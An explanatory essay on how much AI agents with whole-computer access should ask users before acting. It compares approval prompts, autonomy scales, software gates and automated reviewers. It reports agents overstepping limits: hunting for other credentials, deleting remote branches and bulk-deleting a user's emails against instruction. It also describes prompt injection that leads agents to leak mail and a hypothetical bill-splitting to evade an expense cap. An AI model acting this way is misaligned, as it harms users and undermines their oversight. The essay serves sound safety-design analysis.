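# Step-by-step approval or uninterrupted work: how AI agents with access to a whole computer should involve their users

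## What system-wide access means and how a person can stay involved

An AI agent is an AI model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats until a task is done or it stops to ask. Some agents now work across a person's whole computer, opening files, operating applications, browsing the web and using accounts the person is already signed in to. Designers have to decide how much to involve the person. The agent can ask before it acts, complete a task without stopping, or do something in between. Designers disagree about which is safer and which is more useful.

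An employee might ask an AI agent to file the expenses from a business trip. Some of the receipts are photos in a folder, the hotel bill is in the inbox, and the claim has to go through the employer's expense site. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar task as its main example. The agent first plans to transcribe each photo, extract the vendor and amount, categorize each expense and submit the claim. It then acts one step at a time and reads the result of each step. If the expense site flags the hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent needs the expense policy from the company's shared drive, because it has no record of the cap or of what other rules might apply. In Anthropic's version, Claude pauses to ask whether to fetch the policy, and once the user agrees, it works the policy into the plan and continues.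 An agent could also fetch the document without asking or, much worse, split the bill into two smaller ones to get under the cap. The loop of planning, acting and reading results doesn't determine which of these the agent does.

How often an agent stops to check with its user depends on both the model and the setup around it. Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model; the harness, which is the instructions and guardrails it runs under; the tools, such as email or the expense software; and the environment, which is where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. One line in the harness could make the agent flag every expense over a hundred dollars, or hold every claim until the user confirms it, so two agents built on the same model can differ widely in how often they stop.

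### What the access adds

A chatbot can read a photo of a receipt and give back the total, but it cannot file the expense claim. An assistant with access to one or two places can do more. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that gained access to Mac files in July 2026, can build a budget spreadsheet from saved invoices, but it sees only the folders the user links to it, and the user can cut off that access at any time, according to MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026).

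System-wide access is permission to act across a computer's files, applications, browser and signed-in accounts, rather than within a single application. Google moved much closer to this in November 2026 with a new version of its Gemini app for the Mac. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how it works. The user adds a short command to the request, and Gemini finds the application the task needs, draws up a plan and carries it out, over dozens of actions if necessary. It can also move data between websites and programs on the machine. All of this happens in a background window, so the user can do something else in the meantime, and probably won't be watching if they do.

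In macOS 27.2, a single permission lets an app send the user's email, edit photos, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app on the Mac, according to Apple's description, reproduced in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). Version 27.3 splits this permission into one for assistive technologies and another for tools that automate tasks. With the second, the user can choose which apps a tool may control, allowing Mail but not Messages, for example. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) explains that the changes, which reached users in a beta version in mid-November, cover apps that use AI agents. Apple had already given agents as a reason for tightening Full Disk Access, a related permission that opens files across the whole drive and that the company calls an "extraordinary level of access"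 (Six Colors, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, 2026).

A mistake does more harm when the agent can carry it from one application to another. If an agent with access only to the folder misreads a receipt, it puts a wrong number in a spreadsheet. An agent that can also use the expense site turns the same misreading into a false claim for money in the employee's name. It may then delete the photo that would have shown the error while tidying up. If it emails the hotel for a corrected bill but picks the wrong address, a stranger receives the employee's itinerary. Sending an email is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effects. Because the employee is already signed in everywhere, the services can't easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the employee's.

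How much an agent can access is separate from how independently it works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines "agency" as the capacity to act intentionally, which shrinks when an agent has few tools, and "autonomy" as the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user's involvement. A program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. System-wide access gives an agent a great deal of agency. How much autonomy to give it is a separate choice, and the argument over approval is about that choice.

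### Four moments of involvement

Before the task starts, the person can still change the goal, what the agent may reach, and what it may do there. In Claude's apps, users can set a rule for each kind of action that always allows it, always asks about it or always blocks it. Someone might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Some products also let the person approve a whole plan in advance, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, networks and programs it can reach. But the person knows least at this stage, and few people who hand over a folder of receipts will think to write a rule about nightly caps.

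The agent can show an approval prompt just before an action, asking the person to allow or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A refusal stops the step before it has any effect. But the person judges only that step, and refusing it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. For example, when the expense agent asks whether to submit a claim for $1,140, it may have misread a receipt ten steps earlier.

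While the agent works, the person can watch and step in. Gemini's Mac app, for example, shows its progress in a preview pane and accepts feedback mid-task. The person can still change anything the agent has not yet done, if they notice a problem in time. But stopping halfway can cause problems too, such as leaving only half the receipts in the system.

After the agent has acted, the employee can only try to repair mistakes. They can read the log of what the agent did, withdraw a claim that the finance department has not yet paid, and restore a deleted photo if a backup exists. Programmers can inspect an agent's edits and reverse them with version control, the software that records every change to a project, but there is no equivalent for sent email. Anthropic mentions version control in explaining why Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a separate AI model stands in for the human approver,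 allows edits inside a project without checking them.

Products usually combine several of these moments. In the launch post that Deutscher quotes, Michael Friedman, who manages the Gemini app at Google, promises three of the four: users choose the apps, can follow each step and pause the work, and "approve key actions before they happen". How much control that last promise gives users depends largely on which actions count as "key". Submitting the claim surely does, but it is less clear whether opening the inbox does.

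In a human-in-the-loop design, the agent cannot take some or all actions until a person approves them. Under supervision, the agent proceeds by default while a person watches and can interrupt. In seamless operation, the agent works through the task without stopping for approval.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale that varies only the role the design leaves to the user. At every level, their example agent has the same model and tools and shares an ordinary computer with its user, including the file system, browser and terminal.

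| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | The whole workflow; the agent acts only on request, or once the user accepts a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | The plan, the division of work, and the agent's own part, which the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Direction: the user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
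| 4 | Approver | The agent | Consequential actions, passwords, and obstacles that the agent cannot get past alone |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | An emergency off-switch; otherwise the user can only read the activity log |

(Confusingly, OpenAI's product called Operator is at level 2 on this scale, not level 1.)

At level 3, the expense agent would show its plan before starting, and the employee might tell it to leave out the minibar. When the site flags the hotel bill, the agent would ask how to handle the amount over the cap. Because the question is open, the employee has a chance to mention that a manager agreed to the expensive hotel over the phone, which no file on the computer records. At level 4, the agent would display the plan without waiting for comments. It would look up the policy, draft a justification for the overrun, and ask the employee only once, at the end, to approve or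 reject the finished claim.

The levels differ in the kind of question the agent asks as well as the number. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a level 4 agent picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it, while a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Confirming a choice is quicker than answering an open question, and easier to do without thinking. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, along with the difficulty of getting an agent to recognise which actions are consequential.

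They are even more wary of level 5 and think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because simple errors compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They see some room for it where a user's input would make the result worse, or where a closed environment keeps the consequences away from the outside world. An agent signed in to someone's email is far from being in a closed environment.

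The scale fits real products only loosely. A person who can watch and pause Gemini has more control than a level 5 observer, but is not really an approver while Gemini works without asking for anything. Permission rules also make an agent harder to place on the scale, since the same agent can be at level 4 for calendar invitations but read the calendar without ever asking. The scale's underlying claim that developers choose an agent's autonomy still seems right, since they can build even a very capable agent to stop before every step.

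### Why an agent might do harm

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- An overeager action is a step taken to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from the log, an agent hit a login error and began searching through configuration files for other credentials, without asking.
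- In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. It deletes a folder of receipts as its own working copy when the whole team shares that folder.
- Prompt injection means instructions hidden in content the agent reads, meant to turn it from the user's task. An email in the inbox instructs the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and the agent complies.
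- The agent may pursue a goal of its own. A hypothetical case would be an agent that files the receipts as asked and also saves the expense site's password, for a purpose that nobody gave it.

Anthropic wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. That judgement dates from the time of its Claude 4.6 models and may not hold for later ones.

In all four cases, the company's remedy is to block the action. A person or a system has to recognise the action first, and the causes make that hard in different ways. Overeager actions involve no hostile reasoning and look like sensible problem-solving. In another case from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent chose branches by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them from the remote server, though the user may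 have meant only the ones on the local machine. An agent that honestly misjudges an action is likely to misdescribe it too, so an approval prompt can pass the error on to the person.

The risk from prompt injection grows with the agent's access. Anthropic points out that each additional source the agent reads gives attackers another way in, and each additional tool gives them something more to use. The expense task has both problems, because anyone can email the inbox and the agent that reads it can also submit claims for money.

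### The 1997 debate

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records a debate, held at two conferences, over an earlier form of this question. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at things on the screen and make quick, reversible changes with immediate feedback. He argued that people who feel in control of a system can take responsibility for what they do with it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, answered that people would have to delegate, because computers were becoming too complex and their users too overloaded to do everything by hand. She said she would rather leave her car to a mechanic, and give up control of the details, than repair it herself, even if the engine had a perfect interface. Some of her group's agents already worked in a similar way. The owner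 of a second-hand CD could tell one to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months to sell it. Both still wanted users to have some oversight. Maes wanted them to understand their agents and be able to bypass them, and Shneiderman wanted designers to show people enough of what was happening that they could supervise. But Maes also said that she had kept to applications in which errors would do little harm, such as showing a user an unwanted web page, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. An agent that can read a mailbox and claim money from an employer could do much more harm by making a mistake.

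## The case for asking before the agent acts

The obvious precaution with an agent that can do this much harm is to make it ask before it acts. People who favour this can mean either of two designs. In the strict version, the agent asks before every step, even opening a folder or clicking a link. In the selective version, it reads and drafts freely and asks only before actions that affect the world outside the task, such as submitting the expense claim or emailing the hotel.

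With the strict version, nobody has to decide in advance which actions matter, which is harder than it sounds. Opening a web page looks harmless, for example, but the page's address can carry private data out of the computer. Step-by-step approval also gives the employee a chance to spot a misread receipt immediately rather than ten steps later. But a claim with a dozen receipts could easily take a hundred steps, and people who face that many prompts tend to stop reading them. An employee who did read them all would save little effort over filing the claim by hand.

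Selective approval is easier to defend because it can work even if users aren't excellent reviewers. They answer a few questions per task and only have to stop some harmful actions that nothing else would have stopped.

### Why ask first

Before adding safeguards to Operator, its first browser agent, OpenAI tested the model on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. The reminder shows why fixing an error later is a poor substitute for preventing it. Correcting the date takes seconds,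 but the user may only learn that it was wrong after missing a dose. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, though people also give them longer tasks and more access.

Even a better model would need to ask what the user meant, because it would still have no record of the manager's phone call about the hotel and could only guess whether the "old branches" included the ones on the server. But the question helps only if it shows how the agent understood the request. A user has a much better chance to object when asked "Delete these 40 branches from the shared server?" than when asked "Run this command?"

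A person can also stop an agent that someone else has misled. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research tools and a terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of how well the model resisted prompt injection without the product's other defences. In its visual browser, the model ignored attackers' instructions 95% of the time when they were simply irrelevant to the task. When the attack required it to fetch private data and leak it, the model resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the later of two Operator models. A user who sees that the agent is about to send a password reset code to an unfamiliar website can refuse, because the attacker wrote the hidden text to influence a model and the user need never read it. This only works if the agent asks first, and a hijacked model may not ask.

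Asking just before an action gets the user's consent to that particular action. Someone who connects an inbox to an agent has agreed to give it access, but can't yet know what the agent will find there or where it will try to send it. Asking also leaves the decision to the person who will probably have to answer for it. If an employee will have to explain a false expense claim, it seems only fair that they see it before the agent submits it.

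### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known general argument for keeping people in control. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed product marketing, industry surveys, news coverage and earlier research to assess how greater agent autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. They conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

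Some of their reasons bear directly on system-wide access. Steps that each look safe can combine into something harmful, so a check on single steps may miss it. An agent that operates the same screens as a person can delete files, impersonate the user on social media or spend money on a stored card without setting off any warning system. An agent with access to phone conversations and social media could also publish intimate details about people who never agreed to its involvement. (This last example is awkward for the consent argument too. The user's approval is not the consent of everyone else in the inbox.)

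In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident supports human checking, but those people had other sources to compare, while someone answering an approval prompt often has little beyond what the agent displays.

The conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" to mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They place the multi-step agent below that level. It chooses what to do, when and how, but only from functions that developers have given it. An agent with a fixed email tool that writes to the hotel without asking anyone would count as a multi-step agent, so their objection to full autonomy doesn't rule it out. They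 favour "semi-autonomous" systems, which keep some human control, and they want reliable ways to override an agent and say no to it, but they don't argue that it must ask before each email.

Mitchell and colleagues survey possible harms and benefits but do not measure how often either occurs. For five of the 14 values, including efficiency and assistance, they accept that more autonomy may bring benefits as well as risks. They still find no clear benefit in full autonomy. That is a good reason to avoid full autonomy, but it does not establish how often a less autonomous agent should stop and ask.

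### What ChatGPT agent asked about

For Operator, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In OpenAI's example of buying shoes, Operator could search for a pair and go to the checkout on its own, but had to ask before completing the purchase. It was supposed to refuse some tasks, such as trading stocks, even if the user approved them.

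ChatGPT agent followed the same approach. OpenAI trained it to ask before "finalizing actions that affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In testing, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, though OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the evaluation. The two Operator models had scored about the same, at 90.8% and 92.1%.

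The agent did much better on the actions that mattered most. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to permissions (on a document in cloud storage, for instance), and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials behind these rates, so it's hard to say how often an agent with very many users would make a payment without asking.

All of these figures measure recall, the share of necessary questions that the agent asked. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so recall doesn't measure how many needless questions users had to answer.

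Recall also doesn't measure whether users answered well when the agent asked. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked 92% of the time when it should have. The estimated reduction is suspiciously close to what you would get by assuming that users catch every mistake they are asked about, which they probably don't.

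OpenAI added a second safeguard, Watch Mode, for situations where a mistake or an attack could do more damage. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, Watch Mode turned on and stayed on for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent paused automatically. Operator's version showed the user a warning and let them either keep the task paused or monitor it.

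Watch Mode checks that the user is present, which doesn't guarantee that they are paying attention. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says a task usually takes 5 to 30 minutes, so anyone who delegates work in an inbox may have to sit with it for half an hour. The page still described both confirmations and Watch Mode in mid-2026. OpenAI has since allowed less supervision in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes an optional "locked use" setting that lets Codex operate desktop apps after the Mac has locked, when nobody can be watching the screen.

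### Instructions and gates

In February 2026, Summer Yue used OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to go through her email inbox. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent bulk-deleted hundreds of messages without her approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on to kill its processes.

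According to Yue, the real inbox was too big. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session fills that space, the software compresses what came before. She says her instruction was lost in this process, known as compaction. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the agent as ignoring her commands. If Yue is right, the agent no longer had her instruction, and a more obedient model would have done the same thing. She wasn't certain of every detail, and thought she might have missed one of the "be proactive" instructions when she deleted them from the agent's files beforehand.

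Yue's request for confirmation was a text instruction that the model had to keep, read and follow each time it chose an action. With a gate, ordinary software enforces the rule. When the model tries to delete something, it sends a request to the harness, which checks the type of action against a list. If deletion is on the list, the harness shows the user a prompt and holds the request until the user clicks "Allow". This works even if the rule is no longer in the model's context. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, has a gate like this for permanently deleting files. A similar gate for email would have stopped Yue's agent at the first batch.

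OpenClaw apologised to Yue and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting, but that rule is still an instruction.

Training falls between the two. ChatGPT agent learned to ask in training, so compaction can't delete that behaviour the way it deleted Yue's message. But the model still has to recognise each action that calls for a question, which is why it scored 91.0% and not 100%. Watch Mode's automatic pause is closer to a gate, since it depends on what the user does. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky operations on the user's screen, such as stock trading, but its *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that these limits "aren't absolute" and tells users not to rely on them as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps.

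Designers will find it difficult to put gates on every dangerous action when an agent has system-wide access. Anthropic states that Cowork's deletion protection doesn't cover computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen. This is probably because software can easily recognise a request to delete a file, whereas it registers a click on a "Delete" button only as a click at some point on the screen. An agent that controls the screen could also, in principle, click "Allow" on its own prompts. OpenAI's *Computer Use* deals with this by barring Codex from operating terminal apps or Codex itself, because either could let it get around its own security rules. Codex also cannot approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts. Gates are therefore more reliable when an agent has a short list of well-defined tools than when it can use the whole computer as a person does.

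### How products ask in late 2026

The main computer-use products mostly use the selective version, though their lists differ. The table gives the rules from five company guides: the Cowork and Codex guides above, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and, for Gemini on Android phones, Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

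| Product | Asks the user before | Refuses, or leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions, financial trades |
| Claude computer use | Using each application | Investment and cryptocurrency apps, off-limits by default |
| ChatGPT desktop browser | Sharing personal information, buying, deleting, changing account permissions, sending messages | Entering passwords |
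| Codex computer use | Using each application, unless the user chose "Always allow"; sometimes sensitive or disruptive actions | Terminal apps, Codex itself, administrator logins, the Mac's security prompts |
| Gemini in Android apps | Sending messages, changing details such as a delivery address | Passwords, payment details, final payment, signing in, new accounts |

Permission to use an application is very coarse. Once the employee has let an agent into the mail app, the same permission covers reading a hotel bill and emailing a stranger. Anthropic also warns that a link Claude clicks in an approved app may open in another app the user never approved.

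For payments on Android, Gemini may stop and ask the user to take control and finish the transaction. It is much harder to buy something absent-mindedly this way than by pressing "Allow". Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask before sending messages, and it lists placing an order without the user's confirmation among the risks.

ChatGPT's browser has the most careful rule on consent. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT tells the user what sensitive information it will send, where and why, and asks for approval immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the whole task. Text on a website doesn't count as the user's approval. In principle, this addresses the worry about prompt injection, but the guide doesn't make clear how much the rule depends on the model's training and how much on a gate that blocks the action without approval.

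Users can still choose the strict version. In the newer side panel of Claude in Chrome, the "Manually approve" mode, formerly "Ask before acting", makes Claude ask before each action. But the default there is now "Automatically approve", in which Claude checks its own actions for safety and stops to ask only when needed. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools, and actions that would be hard to undo, like sending messages. It also tells users to watch for signs that the agent is straying from the task, and not to expect to validate every command. For work with local files and commands, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") suggests starting in a mode that asks only when the agent wants to use the internet or leave its workspace.

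### Who takes the blame

A well-known reply to the responsibility argument comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who described the "moral crumple zone" in work published in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the pilots to handle a situation they did not understand.

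An approval prompt can do the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the expense agent splits the hotel bill to get under the nightly cap, then shows the employee a total and a "Submit" button. When the employee clicks it, the finance department receives a false claim in the employee's name, and the software company gets a record that the employee agreed. The employee had no real opportunity to object, because the prompt didn't show what was wrong.

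This is a strong objection to bad prompts, but I don't think it follows that agents should ask less.

Under Anthropic's guidance for Cowork, users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including scheduled tasks that run while they are away. An employee who never sees a prompt is just as responsible as one who does, but has even less control. Asking for approval gives the employee some control if the prompt shows what will happen, the employee knows enough to judge it, and refusing is practical. Otherwise, it is fairer for the company that built the agent to take on more of the responsibility.

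Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and this oversight must involve more than clicking to approve. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that ranks job applicants for an employer could be high-risk, but one that files its own user's expenses almost certainly isn't. The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the dates may have changed.

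Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. These measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The article requires approval before anyone acts on a result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm the match separately. For other high-risk systems, it requires the ability to intervene, so a competently supervised agent could comply without asking before each action.

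## The case for letting the agent work without interruption

An agent that keeps stopping for approval can't get much done while its user is away. In March 2026 Claude Code still asked before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction that the computer carries out directly). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative, called this a safe default but said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. If the employee starts the expense claim before lunch and the agent stops to ask a question two minutes later, the claim will make no further progress until the employee returns.

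The companies that make this argument still want agents' actions to be checked, but they want an automated reviewer to answer most of the approval prompts, as a model does in Claude Code's auto mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe OpenAI's version for Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). They think developers should aim for agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. They wrote in April that this had not happened yet, though a footnote suggests it could happen as soon as late 2026.

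### What interruptions cost

The person approving agents' commands becomes the bottleneck once the agents work for hours or several work at the same time, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's blog. Suppose an agent works for five minutes between questions, and each question takes a minute to read and answer. One person can then keep six agents busy, because the first is waiting again by the time the person has answered the sixth. If the agents worked for 45 minutes between questions, one person could keep 46 busy.

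Nobody could properly check the work of 46 agents, so reviewing the results would become the bottleneck. But people can review finished work when it suits them and judge it as a whole instead of one command at a time.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. Zhou told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. The task suited uninterrupted work because the agent could measure whether each experiment had improved the result.

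Most questions that agents ask are also about harmless things. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval to do anything outside it, which is often a mundane network request. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

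Some interruptions are useful, though, because they let the employee mention things like the manager's phone call. An automated reviewer can judge whether a command looks dangerous, but it has no more information about the call than the agent does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode in Claude Code also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it.

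### How prompts can make people less safe

Frequent prompts may also reduce safety. Gomes and McPeak argue this about Cursor, another coding agent, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, and Trębacz and colleagues argue it about Codex. People who are tired of prompts may stop reading them, and some find a way to stop them from appearing.

The simplest way to let an agent work without interruption is to turn the checks off. In Codex, users do this by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. Claude Code has an equivalent setting that lets the agent run almost anything without asking. A sandbox is a safer way to avoid prompts, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

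Users can also write a very broad permission rule. Someone who keeps approving harmless Python scripts might allow every command that starts with the word "python". Such a command can run any Python code, including code that could delete a folder or upload the contents of an inbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI had this rule. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with the new copy's protections off.

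Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow almost anything.
- 62% had either bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
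- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all these users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited permission. If not, about a quarter of all users did.

How much harm approval prompts prevent depends on how well they work when they're on and how many users leave them on. Suppose a strict design stops 60% of harmful actions while it's on, but half its users turn it off, so it stops 30% overall. If a lighter design stops only 40% but 90% of users keep it on, it stops 36% overall. A design that looks weaker in a test could therefore prevent more harm in use.

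The June figures make this plausible but don't prove it. Bypassing the checks can be reasonable in an isolated environment, the only place Anthropic recommends it, and the 25% doesn't separate those sessions from reckless ones. The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command. Some people would probably turn the checks off no matter how rarely the agent asked.

It isn't obvious why people stop approving actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate was above 40%. Anthropic took the increase as a sign of growing trust. It could also reflect weariness with prompts, which the company wrote about in August.

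The argument for uninterrupted work is much stronger against asking before every step than against asking only before selected ones. An employee who gets only two questions per expense claim has little reason to turn off approval requests.

For people who have already written broad approval rules, though, switching to auto mode can increase protection. Auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so the automated reviewer can check commands those rules would have allowed. A fair comparison has to use people's actual settings, which often don't include careful manual approval.

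### Does uninterrupted work get more done?

The February study measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, from when it starts until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so people were still mostly using the agent for short pieces of work.

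Anthropic argues that this growth points to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns lengthened steadily, whereas they should have jumped with each release if better models alone were the cause. The argument is reasonable, but turn length is an awkward measure because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn and a stuck one can produce a very long turn. The longest turns also shortened somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

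The same study reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models were also improving, so people may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

Vorwerck reports that by August 2026, Claude was working nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This increase follows almost automatically from removing most of the prompts, and it doesn't measure how much useful work the agent did in the extra time.

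The most direct evidence on output is that, among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, developers who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than those who didn't. Developers weren't randomly assigned to auto mode, so early adopters may already have been more productive or had work that was easier to delegate. Pull requests also vary enormously in size and value, and someone still has to review them.

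The August change of default would have allowed a better comparison. It switched many people who had never chosen auto mode to it, while Enterprise customers stayed on manual approval for some weeks. Comparing how each group's output changed would remove some of the bias.

### Should the law require approval?

In the February study, Anthropic argued that it was too early for lawmakers to require particular forms of human involvement. It expected that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wanted requirements to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene, partly because experienced users tend to move from approving actions to monitoring and intervening.

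The study's data on a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude support part of this. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If a law required approval for every tool call, people would be asked about more than 120 reversible actions for each irreversible one. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but in 67% for the most complex. Anthropic thinks this is partly because step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

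But the low share of irreversible actions is also a good argument for a narrower law that requires approval only for those actions. If they are so rare, approving them would take people very little time. Anthropic's objection to prescribing "specific interaction patterns" seems to cover this law too, but its evidence about friction is much weaker here. The 0.8% is also Claude's own estimate, from data in which nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Agents that handle email and payments probably take irreversible actions more often.

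Critics can fairly object that a company selling agents gains from fewer interruptions. Anthropic published its argument against mandated approval about five weeks before it launched auto mode, and in its August announcement it promoted auto mode as a way to get more from models built for long-running work. OpenAI and Cursor also sell agents and make similar arguments about friction.

The companies' conflict of interest doesn't make the argument wrong. They would also suffer if their agents caused a disaster, and Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the automated reviewer's extra computation. The conflict matters mainly because the companies hold most of the data. For instance, outsiders can't easily check how many of the bypassed sessions ran in isolated environments.

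Regulators would also have trouble checking whether a product meets Anthropic's preferred standard. They can easily see whether it shows a prompt, but it's much harder to establish that a user was in a position to intervene. The EU's AI Act already takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, so regulators will have to find ways of judging this anyway.

### How the defaults changed in 2026

Cursor made its automated reviewer, Auto-review, the default for new users and let existing users opt in. Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once.

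Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode as a research preview in March and made it generally available on 10 July. In *Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, Alders (2026) criticises an Anthropic release from 1 July that let the agent continue if the user hadn't answered its question within 60 seconds.

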